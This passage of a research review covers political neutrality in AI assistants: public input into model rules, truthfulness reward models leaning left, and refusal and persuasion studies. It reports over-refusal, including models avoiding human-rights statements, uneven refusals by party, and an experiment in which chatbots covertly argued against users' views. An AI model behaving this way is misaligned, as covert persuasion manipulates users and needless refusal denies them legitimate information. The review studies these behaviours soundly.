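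The public's rules also changed when the model took a side. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's rules explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On OpinionQA, however, the public's model resembled every ideological group less, from very liberal to very conservative, scoring 2 to 3 percentage points lower with each. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The Americans who chose the rules seem to have wanted the model to correct factual errors and stay out of politics, which resembles the epistemic criterion.

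This was one experiment in one country, and the moon landing is a hand-picked example. The researchers did not directly measure how well either model followed its list. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between rules, such as being kind and being objective. These conflicts are often the hardest part of deciding whether to correct someone.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is debatable. OpenAI also had GPT-5 Thinking rank the replies according to the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the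 Spec, which may have inflated the agreement.

Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system turned them into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and also considered risks that the participants hadn't been asked about, such as mass political manipulation. It adopted some of the changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, so the public's role was advisory.

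In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the reasons behind these preferences. For 986 prompts, they collected about 15,000 criteria for a good answer, some of which participants had written themselves. On whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants broadly favoured an answer with arguments on both sides. One criterion was that the model should stay neutral unless the evidence was overwhelming.

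Another prompt came from an imaginary manager who considered women too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants favoured a clear moral objection, but also a neutral tone that didn't scold. For each prompt, Hitzig and colleagues made a short list of up to four highly rated criteria that were compatible with each other. Here they kept a challenge to the stereotype and a warning about the law, and dropped the moral objection and the neutral tone. They warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

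They also tested the criteria on new replies to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people. Individuals preferred the reply that met more of the criteria just over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking of two replies about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore predict the crowd's preferences better than an individual's, which limits their use to a developer who wants to know whom a correction will offend.

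### Truthfulness training and political lean

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether correcting only facts avoids political questions. They trained base versions of Pythia in three sizes as reward models, to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions that often lead models into common errors, and 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods generated by other models.

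They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 had written each pair to give a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic in a similar style. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models. Three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

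The lean varied by topic. Each figure in the table is the overall effect plus the topic's own effect, so a negative figure means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different reward scales, so the sizes of their figures can't be compared.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
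| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Political content in the truthfulness data doesn't explain the lean, because Fulay and colleagues removed what they found (about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others) before training. Style could also produce a lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for instance, a reward model could learn to penalise the word. To test this, they trained a simple model that used only three-word sequences. It showed a similar lean on the obvious truths and falsehoods, so style may explain that result, but it showed no similar lean on the other three datasets.

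Another possible explanation for the left lean is that left-leaning statements are true more often. This is plausible for climate change, where one side of the political debate more often disputes well-established findings. It is less plausible for labour unions, the topic in the table with the strongest left lean, because many statements about unions express values that no dataset of facts could confirm. It also doesn't explain why the truthfulness models preferred right-leaning statements on the death penalty.

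The association may come from pre-training instead. If people who write carefully about facts also tend to express left-leaning views in the corpus, a model that learns to reward facts may come to reward those writers' opinions too. Fulay and colleagues suggest that models may learn during pre-training how politicised some topics are, but they leave the cause open. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements more persuasively. The study covers only reward models, so it doesn't show that an assistant trained to be truthful must lean left, but it gives developers a reason to test for political changes after correcting facts.

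### Objections and replies

Experts are sometimes wrong, and an assistant that repeats their consensus will spread the error to all its users at once. *Truthful AI* concedes that evaluators can be wrong even about supposedly settled questions. Tillson points out that Darwin's theory of evolution divided experts at first, although Darwin already had good reasons for it. An assistant that waited for consensus would have stayed neutral on evolution for years after the best answer was available.

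That delay seems acceptable, because a neutral assistant could still have explained Darwin's evidence. A false consensus is a worse problem, but an assistant that gives its evidence and says how confident it is lets users notice when the evidence is weak. A developer can also update the sources the assistant consults more easily than remove an opinion trained into the model. *Truthful AI* also suggests that a model could contradict the consensus as long as it states what the consensus is. If there were too many caveats, users would ignore them, as they ignore terms of service. Popular opinion is no safer a guide, unless there is some reason to think that the public knows better than the experts on the question.

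The objection from moral disagreement is that if reason can't settle moral questions, the epistemic criterion gives no grounds for overriding prejudice, and equal respect is just one more opinion that the developer prefers. One reply is that much prejudice rests on factual errors, which evidence can correct. Another comes from public reason liberals, who would limit what schools teach to what all politically reasonable citizens could accept. Equal citizenship passes that test almost by definition, since people who reject it don't count as reasonable. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that this position either has absurd consequences or avoids them only by undermining itself. But a developer doesn't need to settle that dispute to correct claims of ethnic inferiority, because the epistemic criterion and public reason liberalism both justify doing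 so. Neither gives the developer a reason to take a side on abortion.

Concentration of power is a stronger objection. A biased teacher influences a few classes a year, and pupils hear other teachers. A company that trains one opinion into a popular assistant can influence millions of people, who may never learn that the company chose it. The company can't avoid this power by declining to choose the model's opinions, since post-training on ordinary data changes them anyway. But it can limit how it uses the power and disclose that use. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that a written list of principles is easier for the public to understand and debate than thousands of choices by crowd workers.

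However, published principles won't reveal every form of influence. Tillson describes how teachers can steer a class by nodding, raising an eyebrow or questioning one pupil and not another. An assistant can steer users by putting one argument first or giving it the most space, as ChatGPT seems to have done in its election answers. Auditors who check only for explicit opinions would miss this kind of override, whether or not the developer intended it.

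Corrections may also spread to questions they weren't meant for. The truthfulness models' preference for one side on labour unions is a possible example, and the shift in GPT-4.1's views on criminal justice after training on economics is a clearer one. A developer can reduce the risk by including examples that separate a fact from the politics around it, such as an answer that affirms that humans are warming the climate and then gives the arguments for and against a carbon tax. The developer can also compare the model's answers on unrelated contested questions before and after the correction. If training on vaccine safety makes a model more favourable to gun control, the developer has a reason to undo that change, because the evidence about vaccines doesn't support it.

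## Withholding a view

A developer who corrects factual errors still has to decide what the assistant should do when someone asks whether abortion should be legal or how high the minimum wage should be. One option is to abstain, by refusing, avoiding the question or giving a balanced answer. Balanced answers need to be tested for coverage and fairness, while the main question about refusal and avoidance is what users lose.

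### Refusing and avoiding

An assistant can withhold a view by refusing to answer or by avoiding the question, which means giving the user something related instead. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give the example of someone who asks what share of a budget should go to schools and is told that schools serve students aged 5 to 18. They define avoidance as a reply whose meaning is more than a set distance from the answer the user wanted. Users can recognise a refusal, but they may think an avoidant reply means the assistant misunderstood them, and ask again.

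Developers can train either behaviour by adding demonstrations that pair political questions with refusals, or by rewarding replies that don't take a side. They can also write an instruction into the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. The instruction is easy to change, but Fisher, Appel and colleagues warn that such instructions often fail on coded language and implicit bias. Developers can also use a separate classifier to send political questions to a fixed reply or to a more cautious model. They already use classifiers for unsafe content, but for politics, someone has to decide how political a question must be before the assistant declines it.

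A classifier strict enough to catch every request for an opinion will also block harmless questions, which are far more common. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A million such conversations would include about 57,500 political ones, 100 of them asking how to vote. A classifier that caught all 100 and wrongly blocked 1% of the other political conversations would block 574 of those, almost six for every request it correctly blocked.

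Fisher, Appel and colleagues point out that over-refusal could keep members of a minority from learning what their rights are. They also asked several models for opinions on 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought a model should simply affirm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided 16.7% of these questions and gave several viewpoints on another 68.8%, while GPT-4o answered 64.6% directly. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o classified the replies and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75% of the time, but a model that treats freedom from slavery as an open question has learned to abstain too widely.

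Refusals can also favour one side. Potter and colleagues used an automatic detector to count refusals when they asked 18 models about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump:

| Question | Refused about Biden | Refused about Trump |
|---|---|---|
| What are the policies? | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| What are their positive effects? | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| What are their negative effects? | 35.6% | 16.9% |

Someone who asked about drawbacks therefore got an answer 83% of the time for Trump's policies but 64% of the time for Biden's. Each refusal looks neutral on its own, so an auditor has to compare matching requests to find the slant. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of Sweden's 2026 election, makes this comparison by prompting models to write for and against 107 propositions and counting refusal as a possible response.

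A factual answer can sound like an opinion. Fisher, Appel and colleagues note that if someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, the reply "The current allocation for K-12 education is 30%" may sound like approval of 30%. The assistant has given an accurate figure and no opinion, but it has offered that figure as the starting point.

### Influence at scale

The main reason to accept these drawbacks is the power of a company whose assistant talks to millions of people. If the assistant consistently leans one way, it pushes all of them in that direction, so even a small effect on each could add up. Whether it does depends on how much these conversations change people's minds.

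Potter and colleagues tested this with 935 registered American voters during the 2024 presidential race. In the study, 695 voters discussed Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges, while the other 240 wrote down their own political thoughts. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but the models' replies favoured Biden. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the discussion or writing task.

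Among participants who talked to a model, Biden's average score rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Trump supporters raised their score for Biden from 8.1 to 10.6 and neutral participants from 50 to 54.2, while Biden supporters stayed at 93.1. If each participant had voted for the candidate they scored higher, Biden's lead would have grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead would have grown more than the average score because a small change in score is enough to decide an undecided participant's vote.

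The experiment doesn't show that the models' lean caused the change, because the comparison group didn't talk to a model. A conversation with an even-handed model might have had a similar effect. Llama 3 favoured Biden most strongly but changed the fewest minds among Trump supporters. Some of them complained about its slant and became firmer in their support for Trump.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them which. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget and could consult the model before finalising it. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who consulted the liberal version gave education 5.0 more and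 cut public safety by 6.6. The researchers measured only immediate effects.

In the largest experiments, researchers instructed models to persuade. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le compared models with real campaign advertisements. Velez and colleagues studied persuasion outside a survey by giving 3,160 voters a working chatbot to use for months. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued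 against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

| Experiment | Instructed to persuade? | Immediate effect | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and colleagues | No | 1.5 to 2.3 points out of 100, against the writing group | Not measured |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | Yes | 2 to 3 points out of 100 | About a third left after a month |
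| Hackenburg and colleagues, four leading models | Yes | 9 to 12 points out of 100 | 36% to 42% left after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Chen and colleagues, first study | Yes | 20 percentage points on tuition for immigrants, 14 on the minimum wage | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | Yes | 21 percentage points | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hints | Yes, covertly | 1 percentage point | – |

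The rows use different scales. The figures in percentage points measure how many people moved into or out of support, and the others measure the average movement across everyone. Chen and colleagues' advertisements changed support by about 14 and 6 points on the same two issues. The models changed it more, but a typical conversation ran to seven turns, while an advertisement lasted under a minute.

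The result in the last row limits the argument from scale. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm views and added features to steer users towards economic topics, yet 40% of the group never saw a mention of basic income. The estimated effect of one percentage point is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a finer three-question measure showed a very small effect. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

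An assistant's lean therefore seems to matter mostly when users bring up politics themselves. For an assistant that nobody has told to persuade, the best estimate of the effect is the two points or so that Potter and colleagues measured right after the conversation, using models from 2024. That could still matter in a close election. If 10 million people discussed a vote with the same assistant and one in a hundred changed sides, 100,000 votes would shift.

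Withholding a view may also protect an assistant's ability to correct people's errors. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and found that it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2026). People may also be less willing to believe an assistant about vaccines if it campaigns on taxes.

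### Rawls and Raz

Philosophers writing about political neutrality have mostly had the state in mind. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), starts from the fact that free people who reason carefully still arrive at different religions and philosophies of life, which he calls comprehensive doctrines. Because the state uses force in the name of all its citizens, he argues that it shouldn't set out to promote one doctrine over another. He doesn't ask that its laws affect every doctrine equally, because any set of laws makes some ways of life easier to keep up than others.

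Fisher, Appel and colleagues think the principle also applies to private AI developers. Part of it does, because careful people disagree about abortion whether they are talking to an official or a chatbot, and a developer has no special insight into who is right. But an assistant can't fine or imprison anyone, and few people think a newspaper wrongs its readers by endorsing a candidate. The comparison with the state becomes more convincing if a few companies answer most of a country's questions and people have no alternative.

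Rawls's principle is also narrower than a ban on political opinions. A government has to set a minimum wage, and it can do so without endorsing a religion. On a strict reading, an assistant could not tell people that Catholicism is true, but it could recommend a minimum wage for reasons that people of any faith could accept.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz rejects neutrality as an ideal for the state. He argues that governments should help people live well, partly by giving them a good range of worthwhile options. By this reasoning, an assistant's withholding a view is valuable only when it helps people run their own lives. Someone facing an obscure ballot measure the night before a vote may be less able to decide for themselves if the assistant refuses to give a view than if it offers an argument they are free to reject.

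### Civil servants, teachers and universities

British civil servants have to serve governments of any party equally well, whatever their own politics. An assistant also serves people of every party, and it should help a conservative with a speech as well as it would help a socialist. Civil servants keep their opinions from the public, but they advise ministers frankly in private. If the user is in the minister's position, the analogy supports an assistant that recommends ways to reach the user's goals without trying to change them, not one that refuses to advise.

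Teachers have different reasons for withholding their views, because their pupils have to attend and depend on them for marks. An assistant's users can leave, so its opinion is less of an imposition, but it may be harder to discount. Pupils get to know a teacher's politics over a year, whereas only 54% of the people who used Fisher, Feng and colleagues' slanted models recognised the bias.

Universities offer a third model. In 1967 a University of Chicago committee under the law professor Harry Kalven concluded that the university should not take collective positions on the political issues of the day, except when an issue threatens its own mission of free inquiry. The Kalven report argued that criticism is the job of individual professors and students, and that an official line would put pressure on those who disagree. This gives an AI company a good reason not to issue its opinions through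 its product. But professors and students can go on arguing in their own names when their university stays silent, whereas a user hears no argument from an assistant that refuses to discuss an issue. The report's reasoning therefore favours an assistant that passes on other people's arguments over one that declines to discuss the subject.

### Is neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that no assistant can be fully neutral. A commitment to neutrality favours some values, such as tolerance and civility. Moderate views are political positions too, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Inaction favours whichever side is stronger, as when other countries stay out of a war between unequal nations. Nobody can fully check neutrality, since the effects of an action are uncertain and outsiders can't be sure of a developer's intentions. Neutrality is also technically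 hard to achieve, because people with opinions select the training data and rate the replies, and a model that is neutral on average can still take a side in a particular conversation.

Rystrøm adds a worry about marketing. When a company presents a model as neutral, the dominant view starts to look like plain fact.

The point about the centre works well against an assistant that recommends a compromise, but less so against one that declines to answer, since saying "I don't take positions on immigration" doesn't recommend a moderate level of immigration. The point about inaction depends on what one compares inaction with. Suppose 60% of voters support a measure, the assistant says nothing, and the measure passes. It would also have passed without the assistant, so silence helped the majority only in comparison with arguing for the minority. The objection is stronger when the weaker side lacks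 information, because an assistant that won't explain voting rules does most harm to people who don't already know them.

Intentions and effects are also easier to check than the argument suggests. Auditors can read a developer's guidelines and training data, and experiments like Potter and colleagues' can measure effects on voters within a margin of error. These checks could expose a large bias, though they would not prove perfect neutrality.

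Fisher, Appel and colleagues largely agree. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and conclude that developers should try to approximate it. One can accept that neutrality comes in degrees without sharing Raz's doubts about it as an ideal. In the refusal figures above, models were 18.7 percentage points more likely to refuse questions about the drawbacks of Biden's policies than of Trump's. A model with a gap of two points would be closer to neutral, even if nobody can say exactly what neutrality would be.

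### Eight approximations

They propose eight techniques, which apply to a single reply, to a whole system or to all the AI systems people use.

| Applies to | Technique | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| One reply | Avoidance | The model gives related information | It can confuse people or hint at a side |
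| One reply | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Long answers, and weak views can look credible |
| One reply | Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its bias | The biased content can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same treatment, as do comparable topics | All the answers may lean the same way |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model matches each user's own lean | It reinforces what users already think |
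| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | The biases remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leans compete | Most current models lean the same way |

Only refusal and avoidance withhold a view altogether. Several of the other options allow a model to be openly partisan, and some conflict with each other. For example, a developer can't give every user the same answer about abortion and also give each user the answer they already favour. The list is therefore more useful as a set of choices for different questions than as a single policy. Fisher, Appel and colleagues sketch a decision tree along these lines, in which the model answers "Where can I vote?" plainly and reserves refusal for harmful requests. Where a balanced overview isn't feasible, they prefer partial information or avoidance to outright refusal.

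The evidence on whether bias labels work is discouraging. Fisher, Feng and colleagues found that people who noticed a model's slant were swayed about as much as people who didn't. The study was small and couldn't randomly assign who noticed, so it doesn't rule out some benefit from labels. But developers shouldn't assume that a warning cancels out a biased answer.

### What silence leaves in place

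A further objection is that an assistant can withhold its opinion and still steer people through what it mentions and how it describes things. The same experiment gives this objection a good deal of support. In a second task, participants asked the model about unfamiliar policies, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. About 81% began by asking what the policy was, and only about 6% sought the model's opinion. Opinions still moved towards the model's slant in most of the comparisons where they had room to move. If the model had declined only requests for its opinion, nearly all of these conversations would have been the same.

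In the budget task, the slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations: safety and veterans' sacrifices in the conservative version, fairness and people in need in the liberal one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, models changed more minds when they made more checkable claims, which also suggests that opinions aren't what persuades people. The settings that made the models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

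A model can favour one side without stating an opinion, simply by how much it writes about each side's strengths and weaknesses. Potter and colleagues found that models wrote an average of 170 words about the benefits of Biden's policies and 147 about those of Trump's. For drawbacks, the averages were 144 words for Biden and 165 for Trump. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that politically loaded terms and built-in assumptions in users' questions also moved models' answers towards the side they signalled. Someone who asks about "illegal aliens" may therefore get a different slant from someone who asks about "undocumented workers", even if neither reply states an opinion.

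In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues found that a chatbot's framing of a topic can change people's attitudes. They paid their participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented its pros and cons evenly or described it more favourably. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, nearly half as much as the open argument about basic income (0.36), and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

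However, a change of opinion isn't always evidence of a slant. Fisher, Feng and colleagues' neutral model declined to take a stance on 76% of the Political Compass questions, yet after talking to it, both Democrats and Republicans became more favourable towards policies that liberals usually support. The model may have described those policies favourably, or people may have liked them once they knew what they were. An assistant that never changed anyone's mind would have to withhold information as well as opinions.

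The objection shows that silence is incomplete, but silence is still useful because an explicit recommendation would add to any influence the framing has. A developer can also work on the framing, for instance by checking whether matching questions about two parties get answers of similar length and tone. Potter and colleagues reduced the left lean of two Llama 3.1 models with representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. They left open whether this can be done without making a model less capable, and whether users want it. Some of their participants said they would rather talk to an AI that took a side.

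## Balanced answers and how they are judged

Researchers have judged balanced answers by counting the positions they cover, by asking readers which party the answers favour, and by asking people on opposite sides whether they approve. The same answer can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Counting the views an answer covers

To test for Overton pluralism, where an answer includes every reasonable position, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built OvertonBench. For each question, they calculate:

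coverage = (viewpoints the answer represents) / (all viewpoints in the Overton window)

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, so a perfect score is 1. A weighted version weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, but a weighted coverage of 0.66.

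The viewpoints came from 1,208 people who matched the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person wrote down their own view on three of the 60 questions and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. Participants also rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each answer represented their perspective. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4. A caricature of a position shouldn't count, because the people who hold the position decide whether an answer represents it.

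Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' scores ranged from 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B) to 0.42 (DeepSeek V3). Representing only one viewpoint per question would score 0.17, and the best answers from all eight models combined would score 0.69. On the weighted version, the average was 0.48. Only DeepSeek V3, at 0.53, beat the 0.52 that a model would get by satisfying only the largest group.

The scores are low partly because the test is strict. About 60 people answered each question, and the 15 most political questions divided them into an average of 9.6 groups of roughly six people each. In a group that small, one dissatisfied person can bring the average below 4. The models' ranking also depends on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions and DeepSeek V3 came last, but on the other 45 questions, on subjects such as work, religion and family, DeepSeek V3 came first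 and o4-mini came second to last.

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict them. The predicted ratings ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human ratings (rank correlation 0.88). The main exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.33 on the political questions from Gemini's predictions and 0.23 from the human ratings.

### Why a broad answer can seem slanted

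The researchers compared coverage on the political questions with Model Slant, a dataset of people's judgements about whether models' answers favour Democrats or Republicans. Models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints. The correlation was moderate (−0.41), but it is based on only seven models, and chance alone would produce one at least as strong more than a third of the time.

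An answer could cover many views and still seem slanted. Suppose a question about carbon emissions divides people into six groups, four of which want regulation for different reasons. An answer that represents those four and one of the others covers five of the six views, but a reader looking for a partisan slant will see four arguments for regulation and one against. A short answer saying that governments must weigh the climate against costs might seem neutral but represent nobody's view.

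*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief.

### Training for coverage

Ordinary post-training may already make answers broader. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) argues that post-trained models combine in one long reply the information that a base model would spread over several. It attributes most of the apparent loss of variety to this merging and to the removal of irrelevant or unhelpful text. The argument works better for open-ended questions than for surveys, where a model can pick only one option.

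Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, use the reinforcement learning method GRPO to train models directly for coverage of perspectives. Their dataset describes everyday situations and lists at least five reference perspectives on each. The model writes its own list of perspectives, followed by a summary. A second model then matches each of these perspectives with at most one reference perspective, so that a vague sentence can't count as several. The reward increases with the share of reference perspectives matched and the share of the model's perspectives that are distinct, and it includes a small bonus for correct formatting.

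When prompted to give several perspectives, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 27.2 out of 100 on a test of how fully its answers contained the reference perspectives. After training, it scored 46.7 without that prompt.

The reference list is the weak point, because a language model wrote the original perspectives and people only reviewed them. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a response can be diverse and still include viewpoints that the relevant population doesn't support. In their review, they found only four studies that tried to cover the views of a real population, and none that did so separately for particular countries or subgroups. The reward also has no term for length, although few users want ten perspectives on a simple question.

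### Approval from opposing sides

Adding one group's perspective to an answer can make another group like it less. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore define neutrality by how much people on each side approve of an answer. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other possible answer would raise one side's average approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer, which they call the point of maximum equal approval, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' average approval.

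Suppose a refusal gets 0.30 approval from both sides, a partisan answer gets 0.75 and 0.45, and an answer with the best arguments for each side gets 0.68 and 0.66. The refusal has no approval gap, but it isn't on the frontier, because both sides prefer either of the other answers. Those two are on the frontier, and the one with both sides' arguments has the smaller gap. In theory, there is exactly one point of maximum equal approval if small changes in wording change approval gradually and each side has some answer it likes more than the other side does.

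Stray and colleagues base the definition on the idea from conflict mediation research that a mediator stays neutral to keep both sides' trust. They would rather have one information source that everyone trusts than a separate trusted source for each hostile camp. They also appeal to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", under which someone who doesn't know which side they will be on has no reason to favour either.

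They tested the definition on 20 American disputes about values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. A standard survey question on each issue divided participants into two sides. The researchers collected 200 prompts, ten per issue, almost all adapted from real Reddit posts. The prompts ranged from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. Five models gave their default answers to each prompt. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

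This produced 1,600 answers. Each of 7,434 participants read four of them, on different issues, without knowing which model had written them or how. For each answer, participants rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. Approval scores run from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so a score of 0.75 means "agree", not that 75% of people approved.

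| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
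| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

Four of the five models' default answers got higher approval from liberals than from conservatives, and GPT's had the widest gap. The lean varied by issue, and most of the defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Grok's default got nearly equal approval from the two sides, but it was on the frontier for only one issue in 20, because other answers usually pleased both sides more. All the defaults did worse when the prompt was politically charged.

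Both conservatives and liberals approved of balanced answers less than they approved of answers written for their own side, but the average drop was under 10%. The drop was larger among conservatives on abortion (26%) and among liberals on moving police funding to social services (14%). Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who disapprove of presenting the other side at all.

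The test's design somewhat favours the balanced answers, because they have one paragraph for each of two sides and the survey divides people into the same two sides. Someone who wants abortion to be legal only in the first weeks of pregnancy has to choose a side, and may find their position in neither paragraph.

### Neutral or merely palatable?

People may approve of an answer because they like it, whether or not it is neutral. In this study, ratings of approval, fairness, bias and inclusion were correlated. Participants considered answers that favoured their own side at least as fair as balanced ones. Their agreement that the response was "fair" was up to 2% lower on average for balanced answers.

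One side's approval is therefore poor evidence of neutrality. Requiring both sides' approval largely solves this problem, since liberals gave the conservative answers only 0.48. But both sides can also approve of a bad answer. If both wrongly believe that crime is rising, they may prefer an answer that repeats the error to one that corrects it. Stray and colleagues expect each side to object to the other's misleading arguments, which would make answers more accurate. They haven't tested this, and it wouldn't catch errors that both sides share. Blandness seems a smaller danger, because participants who disliked an answer often complained about generic talking points.

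Winning equal approval from both sides can also require treating them unequally. Suppose conservatives distrust AI and rate every answer 0.10 lower than they otherwise would. An answer with equally good arguments for each side might then get 0.60 from conservatives and 0.70 from liberals, and a developer would have to tilt it towards conservatives to close the gap. The 0.01 gap for balanced answers suggests this wasn't a serious problem here, but it could be in a country where one party's supporters distrust AI much more.

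Like inaction, equal treatment may favour whichever side is already stronger. Stray and colleagues reply that their measure gives a small side as much weight as a large one, and that people often dispute which side is more powerful. This weighting helps minorities who take part in the survey, but not people the survey leaves out, such as the young teenagers directly affected by child labour, one of the 20 issues.

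High approval from both sides is good evidence that people who disagree could share an assistant. It is weak evidence that the answers are accurate, so developers would need to check accuracy separately.

### The Washington Post's test

The Washington Post's "Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them" (June 2026) asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

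The figure was 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 50% for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as built on conservative principles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. It gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7%.

The Post had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test on two of the models and removes these conditions step by step. The last step also keeps only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes questions built around a fringe position, such as whether the US should conquer new territory for resources.

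| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Most of the one-sidedness in the Post's figures therefore came from the conditions of the test. The 30-word limit left little room for a second argument. The models were also told not to give "the essay" a title, and the post suggests that the word "essay" may have encouraged them to argue for one side. But the conditions don't explain the differences between models, since Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words nearly every time.

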